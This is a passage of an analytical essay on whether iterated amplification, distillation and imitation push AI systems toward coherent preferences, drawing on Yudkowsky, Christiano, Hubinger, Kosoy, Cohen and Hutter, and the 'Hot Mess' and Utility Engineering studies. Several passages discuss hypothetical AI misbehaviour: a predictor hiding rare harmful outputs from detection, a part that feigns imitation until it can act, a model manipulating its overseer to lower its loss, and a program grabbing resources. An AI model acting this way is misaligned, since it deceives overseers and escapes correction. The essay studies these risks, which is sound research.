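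In the critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo's success depends on a formal measure of success at the end of its search, which iterated amplification lacks. Training captures part of what a short search finds, and the next search starts from there, so the program gets some of the benefit of a much longer search. He thinks the formal measure keeps this process directed at winning, because without it nothing would distinguish a better policy from one that is merely different.

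His counterexample is a recurrent network that plays Go, which feeds its internal state back into itself. Running it longer makes its moves somewhat better, but only up to a point. Someone might try to amplify it by training a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. The first network would continue from there for another 200 steps, and the second would then learn to jump to the resulting state. Nothing in this setup checks whether the later states lead to better moves, so play may not keep improving, even though the original network's moves were aimed at winning.

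To use invented numbers, suppose a move wins 40% of the time, but each step brings the network's estimate halfway from its current value to 70%. If the estimate starts at 50%, it is practically 70% after 100 steps. Training the second network to jump straight to that estimate saves time, but the estimate is no closer to the true 40%, and further steps leave it at 70%. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the value estimate for the same position would fall as the program trained on games it lost from there.

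Christiano replies, as he does about amplification in general, that people will converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He thinks that if amplification in effect created a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, it could do good things, although it might still go wrong as a civilisation. But he doubts that the scheme's one-day workers would converge in the same way, and he understood that collecting enough examples of people working for a month would be impractical.

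Charlie Steiner made a similar comparison in the comments under Christiano's 2019 repost. He argued that even a simulated game between two bad players ends with a winner, so it provides information that an amplified system lacks. Another commenter asked whether the humans at the bottom of the tree, who answer without assistants, keep the system in touch with reality. Steiner said they do when developers collect training data, but not when the model simulates the process. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the experiments on toy problems.

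Whether the loop removes a preference cycle depends more on whether H's judgments converge than on whether they are accurate. If H's deliberation about trams, buses and a metro eventually settles on one value for each design, those values act like a consistent Q, and the loop will remove the cycle even if the values can't be checked against an outside score. If H goes on judging each pair by whichever consideration comes to mind, more deliberation may only keep changing which design H favours. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky offers evidence about preferences specifically.

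Christiano also doesn't want the overseer to search for high scores on a simple goal in the real world. He says that tree search used this way would not preserve alignment, but that letting the model "think longer" might. He therefore hopes to avoid the kind of search most certain to make a policy coherent, though it is unclear whether a highly capable system can do without it.

### Students of teachers trained with reinforcement learning

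Developers now often separate the two steps. They train a large model with reinforcement learning and then train smaller models to imitate its answers. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely with reinforcement learning and then fine-tuned smaller models on text that R1 had written. The smaller models received no reinforcement learning themselves, but it had shaped all the text they imitated.

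In the idealised case, a teacher trained with a reward R and a KL penalty of strength β ends up with the policy

p_teacher(a) ∝ p_base(a) exp(R(a)/β),

where p_base is the model before reinforcement learning. A student that copies the teacher perfectly acquires this whole policy at once. It inherits the effects of the reward, along with whatever the reward left unchanged.

In the taxi example, suppose reinforcement learning has taught the teacher to accept the ride from San Jose back to Berkeley only 1% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's choices will also mostly refuse the ride, so it will avoid the loop without ever having lost money. But if nobody offered the teacher the same trip by train, the teacher may still pay for it, and the student will learn to pay for it too.

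Some cycles can survive even when the reward covers the options. A reward model with one score per design, trained on H's 80% verdicts, scores trams, buses and a metro the same, like the equal-utilities student. Equal scores multiply all three options by the same factor, so the teacher keeps whatever preferences the base model had among them, and the student copies those.

The student isn't trained under the pressure that shaped its teacher. If the teacher accepts the third taxi ride 1% of the time, a student that accepts it 0.1% of the time has almost the same excess imitation loss as one that accepts it 3.7% of the time. If both students always accept the first two rides, their expected bills are about $100.15 and $105.76. Training on money would favor the first student, but imitation barely distinguishes between them. Any contradiction introduced by the student's own copying errors will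 likewise persist unless it makes the student's answers less like the teacher's.

At least one developer says it uses iterated amplification. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced language models trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The company describes amplification as using more computation to reach a better answer, with techniques such as reasoning step by step, verifying answers and sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to reach the improved answer with less computation. The announcement doesn't describe a human who breaks questions down with the help of copies of the model, so the overseer is mostly the model itself with more time to think.

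Deep Cogito says that smaller models inherit an upper limit on intelligence from the larger models they learn from, and that its own loop escapes such limits. The first claim is too strong as a general rule, because students can outperform teachers whose mistakes are random. The second claim fits the results from Hex, where apprentices surpassed earlier experts, but those experts had access to the results of simulated games.

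Deep Cogito's next announcement, *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), compares the method with AlphaGo. Most of the new models learned mainly to give directly the answers they would reach after reasoning. For the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, the developers also added a training signal for the reasoning itself, to discourage digressions. Deep Cogito reports that this model's reasoning was 60% shorter than that of a comparable DeepSeek model. Discouraging digressions means grading the reasoning by some standard, so this training may have gone beyond imitation.

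It is less clear how the next version was trained. *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) says the developers used process supervision, which gives feedback on steps of the reasoning and not just on the final answer. *Deep Cogito* (2025), a listing on OpenRouter, a site that sells access to models, instead describes self-play with reinforcement learning, which the company's announcement doesn't mention. If the listing is right, the model's coherence or incoherence would be weak evidence about the effects of imitation alone.

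What the Cogito models inherit also depends on what verifies their answers. For a maths problem or a computer program, a developer can get an outside score by checking the final answer or running the code. But Deep Cogito says it uses the method in all domains, including those without checkable answers, and it doesn't explain in its announcements what verifies the answers there. If a model scores each essay or transit plan separately and consistently, repeated rounds will favour the one with the highest score. If it compares them in pairs and its verdicts form a cycle, the favoured answer could keep changing from round to round, as in the choice between A, B and C.

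## Can an amplified system be highly capable without such a search?

The imitation loss doesn't penalise preference cycles, but developers will use an amplified system only if it does hard tasks about as well as its rivals. Hard tasks, such as planning a transit network or inventing a new way to train neural networks, seem to require a search through possible actions for ones with good consequences. If the search scores consequences consistently, it favours coherent choices, and the next model learns those choices by imitation, as happened in Hex and Go. If each of these steps holds, the demand for capability pushes amplified systems toward coherent preferences even though the loss doesn't.

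How much this would prove depends on how much of the system's behaviour the pressure affects. Suppose a system works on two tasks for the same city and the same passengers, using the fares and journey times from the earlier example of H's transit assistants. In both tasks it searches for the option with the lowest total cost (the fare plus the value of the passenger's time), but it assumes a different value for an hour in each.

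| Task | Value of an hour | Bus | Tram | Metro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the transport plan | $30 | $32 | $28.50 | $27 |
| Review the annual budget | $10 | $12 | $13.50 | $17 |

Each search is coherent on its own task, because a single score ranks all three options, but the system is incoherent across tasks. It would pay up to $5 per trip to replace buses with a metro when drafting the plan, and up to $5 per trip to change back when reviewing the budget. Anyone who could move the decision back and forth between the two tasks could take nearly $10 per trip from the city in each cycle.

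The system could remove this conflict by using the same value for an hour in both tasks. But it might do so only because the city's guidelines give a figure, and it might adopt a new figure without objection when the guidelines change. A system with stable preferences about the world would favour the same outcomes across tasks and over time. The argument that coherent AI systems will seek power depends on preferences of this kind.

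### Does it have to match its rivals?

Hubinger divides the demand for capability into two parts. Training competitiveness means that a team ahead of its rivals could train the system this way without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system can do what people want advanced AI to do. He expects imitating human language to be an efficient way to train systems for highly cognitive tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

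Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that training speed matters. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique published by MIRI, they discuss a scheme that trains a million predictors and weeds out dishonest ones by checking them against real people wherever they disagree. Yudkowsky estimates that this would be a million times slower than ordinary training, and says he could accept a slowdown of about 20 times. Christiano thinks that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach.

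However, amplification may not meet the need for capability. If amplified systems fall behind without a search, developers may replace them with systems trained in another way, whose preferences will depend on that training. A commenter on Hubinger's essay about imitative amplification (his name for the version that trains by imitation) pointed out that HCH would be trivially aligned if its humans had instructions to answer only simple arithmetic questions. A claim that HCH is aligned therefore means little without a stated level of capability. Hubinger accepted the point and said that HCH made of carefully instructed people is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. If he is right, developers may abandon imitative amplification before competition makes amplified systems coherent.

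Another commenter noted that Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that worked on amplification, had moved from imitation to training on the overseer's approval. According to the commenter's summary of their emails, Christiano saw a big problem with imitation once the overseer becomes more capable than the model in training can be. The model then can't reproduce H's best analysis, whereas training on approval lets it look for the best answer within its abilities. Here the demand for capability led to a change in the loss, so even if approval training rewards coherence, that isn't evidence that imitation does.

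### Do hard tasks require a search?

Yudkowsky's test case for amplification is the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which record how the slope of the loss for each weight changes as any weight changes. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, far too many to compute at every step of training. Hessian-free methods need only the table's product with a chosen direction, which they can estimate by comparing the slopes at two nearby points.

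Yudkowsky doubts that his one-day workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation with any understanding of what they were doing. He wanted an example without a simple everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives people who know no calculus a rough idea of a second derivative, but he doubts that any metaphor would let them use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. He isn't sure that workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel.

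Yudkowsky also considers that the workers together might act as a clever genetic algorithm that searches for whatever wins their approval. He would expect such a search, if powerful, to manipulate them. Christiano still hopes to test by experiment whether people can divide up such work, but he ruled out the Hessian-free example because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought he could try tasks that seemed even harder to him, but he didn't know which ones Yudkowsky would consider harder.

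How much an amplified system has to search depends on how the work divides. Suppose inventing a method means making 20 design choices with two options each, which allows 1,048,576 designs. If workers can judge each choice separately, they need only 20 comparisons. If only one combination works and testing the others doesn't reveal how close they are, workers will have to test about half a million designs on average. Real inventions probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues can't show where, because they used tasks with known decompositions, such as applying a permutation 64 times, which takes six doublings and no search.

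Hubinger names flashes of insight as a possible exception. If hard problems need them and a tree of humans can't reproduce them, HCH can't solve those problems. He adds that only the people who supply the training data have to be able to break a task down, and developers can choose and train those people.

Even where a long search is unavoidable, its effect on coherence may be narrow. A search over training methods needs a score, such as how quickly each method trains a network. That score ranks the methods consistently, so the system will be coherent on this task, but it gives the system no reason to rank unrelated options, such as trams, buses and a metro, consistently.

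Searching for the answer that wins the most approval could let an amplified system solve more problems. A commenter on Hubinger's essay thought that imitative amplification is probably the safer choice for problems that H can break down without a search, but doubted that it could solve many others without such a search. The commenter's example was finding better ways to break problems down than people already use. Suppose H normally divides a transit question into cost, capacity and reliability. The overseer might have the copies propose thousands of other divisions and keep the one that H likes best. If the chosen division has the assistants agree on the value of an hour before they do anything else, it will remove the conflict between the transport plan and the budget, along with many others like it.

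This is the most direct way for a search to produce coherence across tasks. But it works only if H approves of that way of dividing the question, and H could just as easily prefer one that lets each assistant choose a convenient value. H's approval may also depend on which two divisions H is comparing, in which case the search may not settle on one.

The overseer could also limit the search. The same commenter suggested automatic checks that discard any answer outside an approved class, and a sceptical judge who quickly rejects anything hard to understand. A model trained by imitation would then copy the answers found by the limited search, even if an unlimited search would find answers with higher approval. The commenter warned that specifying limits that still allow a highly capable system could take a lot of further work.

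### Planning without preferences of one's own

In a review of Shah's essay on coherence, AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that systems that learn to plan by emulating people will lose to systems designed to plan. Kosoy agrees with Shah that the coherence theorems don't imply that an agent will be goal-directed. Kosoy thinks they show only that an agent with goals should maximise expected utility, and that we should expect agents with goals because they are more competitive.

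Kosoy treats amplified systems as the strongest counterexample to this view but expects them to fail. One reason is that planning may not divide into an easy part and a hard part, so a user who keeps some of the planning will slow the system down. Another is that emulating people accurately over long periods, and faster than real time, might take more capability than gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. Developers who waited for good emulators would then be too late. Even if the emulators arrived in time, Kosoy expects rival planners would probably win, partly because they use computation more efficiently.

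Shah agreed that people will want AI systems that find actions with good long-term consequences, but thought that recursive amplification could provide them. A system can find a plan and leave people to carry it out, as Google Maps does when it plans routes without trying to acquire resources or protect itself. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works entirely within a model that its designers gave it. A generally intelligent planner has to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model will include the fact that money and power help with almost any goal. Kosoy also thought that having people carry out the plans would offer little protection. If they can't understand a plan, they are just acting as an extension of the system, and if they can, they might as well let the system carry it out.

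Kosoy is right that separating planning from action offers limited safety, but a planner can know that money is useful without wanting any. It may propose a larger budget when asked to shorten bus journeys, and plan equally well the next day when asked to cut spending. In one of Kosoy's own examples, a proposal called dialogic reinforcement learning, an agent would make long-term plans in the physical world. Yet Kosoy says one could argue that it isn't goal-directed, because its preferences aren't fixed and its beliefs aren't consistent over time.

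Another commenter pointed out that chess and Go programs became superhuman without trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more resources. Someone replied with a hypothetical in which a chess program learns to cause such shutdowns. Its search sometimes uses so much memory that the operating system closes other programs. The search then has more memory, evaluates positions better and wins more often, so training reinforces the wide early searches that use up the memory. The program would be playing chess in the way that scored best, without ever representing the other programs or preferring them closed.

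Shah now thinks that deep reinforcement learning is likely to produce strongly goal-directed systems, though he isn't certain. This prediction is about outcome-graded training. Hubinger suggests that a system needing to act as an agent might learn to do so by imitating people. It would then learn to plan from people whose preferences contain cycles, and imitation gives it no reason to copy their planning without the cycles.

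### What exact imitation demands

The demand for capability has so far come from the tasks, but Yudkowsky argues that imitation is itself one of the hardest tasks. He says it would be easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An imitator needs all its target's abilities in addition to its own, so he expects that a machine able to pass a strict Turing test would probably be smarter than any human. Iterated amplification requires even more capability, because the model has to imitate people together with their assistants.

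Christiano "totally" agrees and concludes that the scheme can't rely on perfect imitation. Yudkowsky worries that developers would need a very powerful AI system before they could begin. In an earlier exchange on Facebook, Christiano replied that the process can start with models weaker than people and improve in small steps, with each aligned model helping to train a slightly more intelligent one.

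If Yudkowsky is right about how hard imitation is, a good imitator will be extremely capable, but its answers won't necessarily be coherent. A program that imitates Shusaku exactly has to predict the move he would make, even when it can find a better one. Similarly, an exact imitator of H might immediately detect that H's verdicts on trams, buses and a metro form a cycle, but it would still have to give all three. The more exactly a system imitates its overseer, the less its answers can exceed the overseer's in coherence.

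People also improve at a task over weeks or months, and an imitator might have to copy that too. A participant in a later online debate about imitation proposed a test. Developers would train AlphaZero to a chess Elo rating of 2,500, show a second network every stage of its improvement, and then freeze the second network's weights. The participant was confident that this network couldn't continue improving to 3,500 by itself, and expected imitators of human researchers to fail in the same way.

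Someone else described how a language model could write out an AlphaZero-style search for Go as text. It would list 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, estimate the value of the 196 resulting positions, and use those estimates to correct its view of the original moves. A model that learned this, even by imitation, would contain a search with a consistent score. But the model would also update its weights as it went along, which the proposed test rules out, and the score would cover only Go.

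Developers could add a separate system that keeps training the model after imitation ends. The participant who proposed the test warned that this might undo what the model had learned from people. For example, a program that learned Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if developers then trained it to maximise its score. The opposing participant wanted to avoid this by training only on imitation, with better algorithms that copy how people learn over long periods. If that worked, the model would learn as people do, including how they deal with their own contradictions.

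### Would a good predictor contain a goal-directed part?

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI system that only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think, although people who propose such a system think it needs none. When someone is asked the time and answers "7:30", the answer depends on wanting to reply, looking at a watch, and having bought the watch earlier, even though the person doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. A machine that answers hard questions likewise has to choose what information to gather and which methods to try.

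In a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to imitation and rebut it. A good predictor of human actions has to decide what to think about, and these decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. According to the argument, most goals are easiest to achieve with control over humanity and all its resources, so the part of the predictor that makes these decisions will seek that control. Cohen and Hutter reply that making the next prediction accurate is a short-term goal, and world domination is of little use for it. They also doubt that this part of the predictor would believe it could affect the world at all.

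They compare two models of what the part's choices do. In one, a choice affects only the computation that leads to the next prediction. The other also describes how that computation, running on a physical machine, might affect the outside world. Engineers build computers so that a running program affects nothing outside before it produces an output, and both models therefore fit everything that has happened so far. The model without outside effects is simpler, so a learner biased toward simple explanations will use it. The predictor may still model cities and people in detail, because predicting H requires it, but it doesn't have to model how its own computation might change them.

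This reply is weaker for iterated amplification than for ordinary imitation. A model's answers go to H, H uses them to write new answers, and those answers train the next model, so effects outside the computation do show up in later data. Hubinger notes that a model that chose its outputs by their consequences might give simpler and less useful answers to make H easier to predict. If H's verdicts went from 80% firm to 99% firm, the lowest possible loss per comparison would fall from 0.500 to 0.056 nats. Training doesn't reward a model for making H more predictable when the model's answer is compared with one that H has already given. But a model that did pursue lower future losses could get them by making all three verdicts in H's cycle firmer, which would leave the cycle in place.

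More generally, a part that coherently pursues accurate prediction has no reason to correct the preferences it predicts. Suppose the predictor starts out giving trams and a metro 50% each, with an expected loss of 0.693 nats. It then puts effort into working out that H will think about capacity and choose the metro 80% of the time, which reduces the loss to 0.500. This well-directed effort makes the predictor better at reproducing H's cycle. Even if Yudkowsky is right that good predictors need goals, his argument shows only that they are coherent at prediction.

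In 2023 he made a different argument, that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter answer that people plan well enough but a little lazily, so simulating them doesn't require perfect planning. They add that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. It then returns a plan, but the argument doesn't show that any part of the system would carry it out. To predict H's work on a transit system, the system would give the subroutine H's goals, including whichever consideration H happened to have in mind.

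A part with its own lasting goals might instead go along with imitating H during training and wait for a chance to act. Cohen and Hutter say that during training such a part would only approve the output of the part that imitates H. Because this takes so little, they say, training should tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They are less confident in this claim than in their others because it depends on how future networks are designed.

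Rare departures from imitation would be hard to detect. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that assigns a one-in-a-million probability to certain harmful messages, which makes its probabilities for everything else very slightly too low. After a million comparisons with real people, the evidence against this predictor is only about 2.7 to 1, and reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons. Christiano's best guess is that a cleverer test would need only a fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor. The imitation loss barely penalizes hidden preferences that show so rarely, but it doesn't favor developing them either.

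If a goal-directed part did arise, its influence might spread. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested that a system with goals in one part will tend to eliminate behaviour that doesn't serve those goals. Shah replied that proving this would require assumptions about the rest of the system.

### Selection by developers

Developers also decide which finished models to keep, and Grace lists this as one of the routes to coherence. In one proposal that Hubinger reviews, H and an earlier model regularly inspect the new one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, and developers can throw it away and start again if it fails. Developers could check for preference cycles in the same way. If they added the result to the training loss, as a related proposal does for catastrophic behaviour, training would no longer be pure imitation.

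How strongly selection favours coherence depends on what the developers test. Suppose each trained model has a 10% chance of losing H's preference cycle through a copying error, and developers train ten models and keep the one with the best test score. If the test includes a trader who offers swaps around the cycle, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is coherent and wins. If the test contains only maths and programming problems, which the cycle doesn't affect, the chance that the winner is coherent stays at 10%. If imitation is exact, all ten models have the cycle, so selecting among them can't remove it.

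Yudkowsky illustrates the same limitation with a program that solves Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily measure how many moves its solutions take, but that measurement won't reveal that the program also uses the computer's memory to send phone signals. Similarly, selecting for a high score won't remove a preference cycle that doesn't lower the score.

Choosing among finished models also becomes less effective as the number of options grows. Six of the eight possible patterns of choice over three options are rankings, but with ten options only about one pattern in 9.7 million is a ranking. Real models don't choose at random, so their odds are much better, but developers who compare a handful of models are still unlikely to remove many separate conflicts at once. The next round of distillation may also bring the cycle back, because H still gives the same three verdicts.

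Selecting the overseer's methods could have a more lasting effect. Suppose developers try two sets of instructions, one that lets each assistant value an hour as it sees fit and another that makes H set the value first. If they keep the second set, every later overseer will weigh time against money in the same way, and the imitation loss will preserve that consistency. This could make the system coherent across all the tasks that use those instructions. But the developers need a reason to prefer the second set. If they grade each transit plan separately, plans that value an hour at $10 and plans that value it at $30 may get equally good grades, and the results of the plans won't be known for years.

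Developers of leading models don't rely on imitation alone. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents, with a penalty for straying too far from a purely predictive model. The argument that imitation is probably safe therefore doesn't cover those models as a whole, and any coherence they show could come from the rewards. The developers' use of reinforcement learning does support the premise that competition pushes them towards training on scores.

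The length of the tasks also matters. A system that answers one transit question at a time can recommend trams today and a metro tomorrow without lowering its score, but a system that runs a city's transit for ten years would waste huge amounts of money on construction if it kept switching between them. If developers select models by their results on long tasks like this, they will favour models whose preferences stay the same for the whole task, and a ten-year task involves a large part of the world. But a model that gives up those preferences when the task ends will score just as well as one that keeps them.

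## What do experiments on current models show?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an amplified and distilled system has more coherent preferences than its overseer. A direct test would start with an overseer whose answers contain known preference cycles, train a student to imitate it over several rounds, and count the cycles in both. For comparison, a second student would be rewarded during training for the money it keeps when a trader offers it swaps. Existing experiments cover only parts of this test, and most don't measure whether a trader could exploit the model.

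### A transformer that imitates an optimiser

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues came closest to such a test by training small transformers to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser looks for the lowest point of a function with four inputs,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b),

which has its minimum at b. The matrix A determines how sharply the function curves in each direction. Its condition number is 50, so the function curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest, like a long, narrow valley. The optimiser moves by steepest descent, and each step has a length of 0.005.

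Hägele and colleagues ran the optimiser from 20,000 random starting points for 4,096 steps each. They wrote every position and the step that followed it as a string of digits and signs, which gave about 80 million examples and 4.5 billion tokens. They then trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next token, using ordinary cross-entropy loss and no reward for reaching a low point. After training, each model started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps on its own, so any mistake affected where its next step began.

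This is distillation by imitation from a coherent overseer, because the optimiser ranks all points by a single function and so has no cycles in its preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether a student becomes a reliable optimiser by copying a coherent one, but not whether imitation removes cycles.

Hägele and colleagues divided each model's error into squared bias and variance. Squared bias is the squared distance from the minimum to the average end point, and variance is the average squared distance of the end points from that average. Both distances give more weight to the steep directions. Larger models predicted the optimiser's steps better, and both parts of the error shrank. But bias shrank much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error in larger models.

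The share of error due to variance also grew as the models took more steps. This share levelled off sooner in the smaller models, because they lost the optimiser's path and stalled. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

The scatter came from differences in how well a model did from different starting points. Random sampling played no part, because the models always chose the most likely token and so always reached the same end point from the same starting point. This resembles a student that gives sound answers to some transit questions and poor answers to others. But an end point doesn't show whether a model stalled or went in a circle, and only going in a circle would resemble a preference cycle.

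### Why error-incoherence is not exploitability

The main measure in the study is error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts:

error-incoherence = total variance / (total squared bias + total variance).

The measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. The formula doesn't involve money or comparisons between questions.

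Suppose a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly with probability p. Under the Brier score, a squared-error measure that Hägele and colleagues used alongside one based on KL divergence, the expected error is 2(1 − p) and the variance is 2p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to expected error, is therefore p. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 99% on that question, because its rare mistakes differ from its usual answer.

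The table shows how this applies to four invented models that compare A, B and C, where the correct ranking is A, B, C. Each model starts with A and meets the same trader as before, who offers to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, at $50 per swap.

| Model | Error-incoherence | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A | 0% | No limit |
| Always ranks C, B, A | 0% | $50 |
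| Gives each correct verdict 70% of the time | 70% | $39 |
| Gives each correct verdict 99% of the time | 99% | $1.50 |

The model with the firm cycle loses the most money and has the lowest possible error-incoherence, while the model that loses the least has the highest. Error-incoherence therefore doesn't show whether a trader could exploit a model.

The ratio can also only be calculated for questions with a correct answer, and H's choice between trams and buses doesn't have one. In their blog post on the study, Hägele and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation because it restricts what they can measure about open-ended goals.

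Part of Hägele and colleagues' framework does apply to an overseer with contradictory preferences. They divide bias into how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what developers intended. If H's verdicts contain a cycle that nobody wants, it is the second kind of bias. A perfect imitator would have no variance and none of the first kind of bias, but it would still reproduce the cycle. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models become more capable and the other sources of error shrink, badly specified objectives will account for most of the error that remains. They think this mattered little in their own tasks, where the objectives were clear.

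### Reasoning length, model size and averaging

Hägele and colleagues also tested language models that were leading or widely used in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question, and for GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

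In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require longer reasoning, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a smaller effect and usually reduced error-incoherence.

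Sonnet 4 kept switching between the two possible answers to a safety question about being disconnected from one attempt to the next. A developer who asked only once might have believed that the model had a settled view.

The effect of size depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Results for Google's Gemma 3 were similar, while Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest questions. Accuracy improved with size throughout, so a larger model could make fewer mistakes of both kinds and still have higher error-incoherence.

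For each GPQA question, the team collected 320 answers from o4-mini and averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 75%. Averaging four attempts reduces this to 43%, and averaging 32 reduces it to 9%.

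An overseer who consults many copies of a model could get the same benefit on questions like these by averaging their answers. Averaging wouldn't remove a systematic cycle, though, because every copy repeats it. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because the system can't undo an action and try again.

They also report a small survey that comes closer to the usual meaning of coherence. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well their behaviour fits a single fixed utility function and a consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. This is evidence about people's impressions, since nobody tested whether any of the entities would pay to make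 a series of trades that left it where it started.

### Disputes over the study

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects that the original paper and its publicity switched between this technical ratio and the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

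RobertM also thinks the paper selectively emphasised its results on model size, because in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. With Gemma 3, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He argues that the small transformers in the optimiser experiment missed the minimum because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the experiment about a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goal.

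That last objection matters less for iterated amplification than for forecasts about superintelligence, because a student that copies a coherent optimiser badly is less reliable than its teacher, whatever the reason. The objection does limit what we can conclude about preferences, since predicting the next step poorly is different from having stable but contradictory preferences.

Two people who worked on the paper replied to the post. One accepted that "coherence" was a confusing term, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The other apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post by Hägele and colleagues but defended the paper, describing the relationship between error-incoherence and model size as complex and the relationship with task length as extremely robust. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence",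 and the revised blog post describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

According to the second reply, AI companies also work hard to reduce their models' overall error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. Similarly, the imitation loss has no term that penalizes preference cycles.

Whether to expect coherence by default is also disputed. Hägele and colleagues point out that language models are dynamical systems and have to be trained to act as optimisers. Systems that optimise a fixed loss form a set of measure zero among all possible dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. RobertM replies, with an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet training produces those easily. The defender of the paper agrees and says this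 was the point, since developers have to work for almost every property they want. Counting possible systems therefore doesn't settle whether developers will get coherence, which depends on what they train for.

One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. An ideal player of rock, paper, scissors picks each move a third of the time, and the measure might count this as noise. Another argued that the study is relevant because a system with strong abilities and a wrong goal should fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are evidence against that combination. This commenter still considered the evidence extremely weak.

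A third commenter suggested measuring coherence partly by how many opportunities for arbitrage exist between an agent's parts or activities. On this view, Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. An amplified system with many assistants could also become less coherent as it becomes more capable. For example, one assistant might value an hour at $30 and another at $10. Someone else replied that a capable agent may tolerate losses from such inconsistencies because it gains more by pursuing its goals than by making its preferences consistent.

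*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts at the same question. It suggests that a short line of reasoning may plausibly justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one may justify more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The critique accepts that length and error-incoherence are correlated but disputes that the experiment reveals anything about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the error-incoherence measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

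The result on difficulty is an empirical fact about these models and questions, even if its cause is unclear. One commenter called it trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't automatically produce a higher ratio. In the two-answer case, the ratio equals the success rate, so it falls when a question gets harder.

### Do language models rank outcomes consistently?

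In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured preferences directly by asking 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the team asked each question several times with the outcomes in both orders.

The team then drew random groups of three outcomes and calculated how likely each model's answers were to form a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. With 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million groups of three, so even a rate of 0.5% would leave more than 100,000 cycles for a trader to find.

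Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. Of any two outcomes, the one with the higher average is more likely to be chosen, so the most likely choices can't form a cycle. The Thurstonian model predicted the choices of larger AI models better than those of smaller ones. Larger AI models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes.

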